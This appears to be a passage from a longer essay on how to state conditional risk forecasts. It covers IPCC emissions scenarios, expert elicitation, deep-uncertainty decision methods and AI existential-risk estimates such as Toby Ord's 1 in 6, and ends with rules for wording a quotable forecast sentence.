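In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions for the 21st century in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The modellers gave none of them a probability and argued that nobody could, because every model omits things its makers don't know about. They described this uncertainty as, in principle, "non-quantifiable and irreducible".

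In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that governments need to know how likely warming is before they can decide what to do about it. He argued that if experts don't estimate the odds, the people who use the scenarios will make their own, worse estimates. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped make the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they wanted researchers to study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that natural scientists can often get probabilities from repeated observations, but the 21st century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on what people choose to do. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarised both positions without endorsing either.

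Schneider was right about the users. In 2001 the climate researchers Wigley and Raper calculated probabilities of warming by treating the scenarios as equally likely, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues point out in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019). Equal weighting makes the probability of each kind of future depend on how many scenarios of that kind the modellers happened to write. If 10 of 40 scenarios have very high emissions, equal weights give such a future a 25% chance. If a team then writes 10 more scenarios like these, the chance rises to 20 in 50, or 40%, although nobody has learned anything about the future.

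Experts would not necessarily do much better. In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that experts' long-range energy projections had been systematically overconfident, but they thought scenarios without probabilities made the problem worse. They argued that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes it harder for readers to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Planners who study four detailed scenarios may therefore end up with a narrower view of what could happen than they started with. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the invasion of Poland supports the claim that detail makes a storyline seem more probable, but it didn't test whether detail makes alternatives harder to imagine.

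### Odds for a given policy

Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest for political choices, such as whether governments will tax carbon. A forecaster can avoid putting odds on those choices by assuming a policy and giving odds only for the rest. Ho and colleagues did this with 66 experts, many of whom had worked on the SSP scenarios. They divided the possible carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 into six ranges and had the experts judge, for each of the 15 pairs of ranges, which was more likely and by how much. The researchers calculated a probability distribution from each expert's answers and let the expert revise it, but few changed it much.

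All the experts had to imagine a baseline in which climate policy would be "mild, at best". In two of the three studies, they also forecast emissions in a world that carries out the 2015 Paris Agreement. In one of these, the ten experts' median estimate for 2100 was 71 billion tonnes a year under the baseline and 57 billion under the agreement. In the other, 16 of 18 experts expected lower emissions under the agreement.

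Only three of the 66 experts gave a median baseline estimate as high as the emissions in SSP5, the only storyline that could reach the forcing of RCP8.5, and none gave a higher one. The experts answered in 2016 and 2017, when many papers still called RCP8.5 business as usual. A reader who saw these estimates alongside those papers would have known that most of these experts expected much lower emissions, even with weak policy.

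The estimates have weaknesses. The experts disagreed widely, and three of them gave medians below zero, meaning the world would remove more carbon dioxide than it emits. Six computer models in another study produced a median of 87 billion tonnes, against 58 billion for the experts. Some people declined the invitation to take part because they objected to putting probabilities on scenarios, so the sample leaves out the strongest sceptics. The study also gives P(D|C) for two policies but leaves the reader to estimate P(C), the probability of each policy.

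Detlef van Vuuren co-wrote the study, yet he and his colleagues attached no probabilities to the seven scenarios they published in 2026. Others are still trying to estimate probabilities for climate scenarios, including the EDHEC Climate Institute in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025).

### Choosing a policy without agreed odds

Nakicenovic later helped propose a way around the dispute. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes climate policy as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities to feed into it or the values by which to rank the results. The paper proposes that analysts start with a policy, rather than follow the usual procedure of estimating probabilities first and then picking the policy with the best expected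 outcome. They run the policy through thousands of possible futures on a computer, separate those in which it does well from those in which it does badly, and look for what the bad ones have in common. They consider probability only after that, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different policy to become the better choice.

The dam shows why this can be easier. Suppose the repair costs 10 million and a failure would cost 200 million. The repair is worth its price if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 10/200, or five percentage points. By the engineer's figures, it lowers the chance by 30 points. Even a councillor who thinks the engineer has exaggerated the effect fivefold should vote for the repair, so the council can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. But if the repair cost 50 million, the threshold would be 25 points, and a small error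 in the engineer's figures could change the decision.

Lempert and colleagues don't claim that their method removes subjective judgment. Someone still has to choose the models, the range of futures and the policies to compare. They think the usual procedure is probably better when scientists can define the problem tightly, or when there is little chance to hedge against several dangers at once.

### Extinction probabilities in AI policy

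The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position close to Grubler and Nakicenovic's in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. One is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of anything like extinction by AI. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The last is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgment, but forecasters' judgments differ enormously.

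Their main evidence for that is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Estimates near the top of the AI experts' range were at least 100 times those near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

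Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Nearly all her forecasts would be perfect. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show that a forecaster without this habit was better.

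That number is so large because most of the imaginary questions are about ordinary events. A test made up only of rare events would reveal her exaggeration much sooner. Suppose she gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance was one in a million. Almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% had been right, there would be only a 5% chance that none would. This would show that she exaggerates rare risks in general, but whether she exaggerates this one would still be a matter of opinion.

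Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but they want each forecast to come with an explanation of how the forecaster reached it. They want governments to ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' answers. In their view, governments should choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and should not restrict the development of AI.

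The first part of this advice resembles Lempert and colleagues' method, but the last part doesn't follow from it. A government that adopts only what would help if the danger were negligible gives no weight to the chance that it is large. One reader asked in the comments why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer with their principle that a state may limit its citizens' freedom only for reasons they can't reasonably reject, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That principle is a view about legitimate government, and people who agree that the numbers are unreliable can still disagree about it.

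Refusing to use numbers also makes it harder to see where people disagree. Someone who opposes a ban on training larger models may think the danger is tiny, that a ban wouldn't reduce it, or that a ban would sacrifice too much. "The risk is too speculative" could mean any of these. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends published numbers on this ground. Its author could see from a table of estimates that Ord rated environmental damage other than climate change ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics, and could question that. Calling both risks "low" would have hidden the difference. Words can also mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and they would reserve the label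 for a figure about a thousand times lower.

In their April 2026 review for RAND, most of which language models drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma and colleagues recommend a middle course in which planners use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for. Defence officials plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle. The researchers recommend treating rapid AI progress in the same way, and agreeing in advance on what should trigger a review of existing plans. For example, officials should revisit any plan that assumed slow progress once AI can complete software projects that take several weeks, or does more than half of AI research.

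This approach works well for preparations that are cheap and useful in several futures. It helps less with a ban, which is expensive and can't be partly adopted as a hedge. It also doesn't avoid probabilities entirely, because a planner who calls a scenario plausible has judged that its chance isn't negligible. The review's analysis is itself conditional, since it largely assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue. The researchers state this assumption in the introduction but not in the summary, which busy officials are most likely to read.

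### Toby Ord's 1 in 6

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known overall figure for catastrophe, a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

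Ord says in the book that these estimates already allow for the efforts he expects people to make. They would have been "substantially higher" if he had assumed business as usual, but he thought such figures would overstate the chance of a catastrophe. He suggests that humanity was heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun and will probably remove one. Taken literally, that is a risk of 1 in 3 without greater efforts, 1 in 6 with the efforts he expects, and less if people do better than he expects.

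The figure "1 in 6" doesn't show any of this. A reader might mistake it for the risk if nobody acts. If they also expect action to halve the risk, they will arrive at 1 in 12, which counts humanity's efforts twice. SFist's added phrase about safeguards could lead readers to make the same mistake with Hubinger's estimate.

An overall probability can also make prevention look unnecessary. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone is confident that a mission will divert it, the overall probability of extinction is close to zero. A government that cancelled the mission because the probability was low would make a terrible mistake, since it was low only because of the mission.

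Ord's estimate for AI is more informative because he split it into two probabilities. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), he gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives his 10% estimate. Someone who has since become almost certain that such AI will arrive this century, but otherwise agrees with him, should now estimate nearly 20%.

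The outcome being forecast can change when people repeat Ord's 1 in 6 estimate. The headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* narrows it to extinction, although the article below it (2023) correctly refers to existential catastrophe. The astronomer Martin Rees had earlier put the chance of a collapse of civilisation at 1 in 2, three times Ord's figure, but he included collapses from which people recover. "We're estimating different things," Ord told his university's magazine in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*.

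Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. The forum post on his estimates calls even that range surprisingly narrow, and the hundredfold disagreement in the later tournament somewhat supports this criticism. The post also notes that it is unclear whether "unaligned AI", the risk Ord puts at 1 in 10, includes AI that obeys a tyrant or AI that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to do what its operators ask.

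In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave about four years after the book came out, Ord says the question people ask him most is how the risks have changed. Even an updated overall figure can't fully answer that. A fall from his 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 could mean that the technology turned out safer, or that governments are working harder to control it. In the second case, the improvement would last only as long as governments kept up that work.

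### Four ways to report the same forecast

An invented forecast makes it easier to compare the choices. A panel of engineers considers the chance that, between 2028 and 2032, an attack carried out with the help of AI leaves at least a million people in one country without electricity for a week. The condition is that by the end of 2027 the country's regulator has not required power companies to disconnect their control systems from the internet. The panel puts the risk at 30% without the rule and 10% with it, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the regulator won't act. The overall risk is therefore

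0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

| What the panel publishes | What a decision-maker learns | What goes wrong when someone shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall 22% | A hospital learns how much to worry when it decides whether to buy a generator. The regulator doesn't learn whether the rule would help. | The outcome and date drop out, and the risk sounds fixed. |
| Only the 30% and the 10% | The regulator learns how far the risk differs with and without the rule. The hospital has to guess what the regulator will do. | The 30% becomes a prediction. |
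| All four numbers | Both get what they need. | Someone picks the most alarming number. |
| Two scenarios without numbers | Both can check whether their plans would cope. Neither learns how much to spend. | The worse scenario becomes the forecast, or readers think both are equally likely. |

The overall figure is the least misleading one to quote alone. Without context, "22%" is still the panel's estimate, but "30%" overstates it by eight points. A panel should lead with the 22% if it expects the press to print only one number and is writing mainly for people who can't influence the rule.

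Publishing all four numbers also lets readers replace the one they trust least. Somebody who knows the regulator well and sees a 90% chance of inaction can work out an overall risk of 28% without asking the panel. The engineers could get the 60% from people who forecast politics and credit them for it, or leave it out and publish the overall risk for several possible values. A regulator might act because attacks had become more likely, so the difference between 30% and 10% measures the benefit of the rule only if the panel answered the lottery version of the question.

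A panel is right to publish scenarios without probabilities when it has no basis for estimating them. It then needs to state plainly that it hasn't judged which scenarios are more likely. RCP8.5 came with such a statement, and many people still took the scenario for the expected future, so the statement alone does little to prevent misreading.

### Rules for the sentence people will quote

Suppose the panel's press release begins, "Under business as usual, experts see a 30% risk of an AI blackout." That sentence follows one good rule and breaks three others. The evidence for all four rules is mostly indirect.

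The condition already comes before the number in the same sentence. That is the right place for it because headlines and summaries often take a single sentence. The British trial with press offices gives this rule a little support. Rewording headlines and main claims changed the news slightly, while suggesting an extra caveat had no clear effect. But the trial tested claims about cause and effect, not conditions or word order.

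Forecasts should name the policy they assume instead of calling it "business as usual." Even specialists use such terms loosely. Ho and colleagues cite the IPCC's definition of a baseline, which includes policies already in force or planned. They also cite papers that use the word for the middle-of-the-road storyline, and their own question specified policies that were mild at best. The problem is worse with AI. The commenter who used the asteroid example argued that AI has no clean no-mitigation baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable simply in order to sell them. Christiano had the same difficulty deciding what a world with no effort to prevent takeover would look like. The panel can avoid this difficulty by naming the one measure that is missing. Ho and colleagues' experts changed their estimates when the policy in the question changed, but whether newspaper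 readers would do the same has not been tested.

A figure that assumes inaction should also be reported with one that assumes action, here the 10%. Without the second figure, readers can't tell whether action would reduce the danger. This rule has somewhat better support than the others because Hirt and Markman found little bias in people who had to explain two outcomes, though reading two numbers may reduce bias less.

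Finally, the sentence has to give the outcome and the date. The reason is more logical than psychological, since a forecast without them can't be checked, however readers interpret it. "AI blackout" could mean an hour in one town, and the difference between Ord and Rees shows how much depends on a definition. Readers can't supply a missing date either. Stating when the panel made the forecast also helps. The first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, came out in January 2025, and Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two updates before the end of that year because AI was advancing so fast.

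The panel's opening would then read:

*If the regulator has not made power companies disconnect their control systems from the internet by the end of 2027, there is a 30% chance that an AI-assisted attack will leave a million people without electricity for a week between 2028 and 2032. With the rule in place, the chance is 10%. We think there is a 60% chance that the regulator won't act, which makes the overall risk 22%.*

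No newspaper will print that as a headline, so the panel should write the short version itself: "Without new rule, 30% risk of week-long blackout from AI attack by end of 2032; with it, 10%." This leaves out the figure of a million people and the details of the rule, but keeps the condition, the alternative and the date. It also makes the condition harder to drop by accident, because an editor who deletes "Without new rule" will probably notice that "with it" no longer refers to anything.
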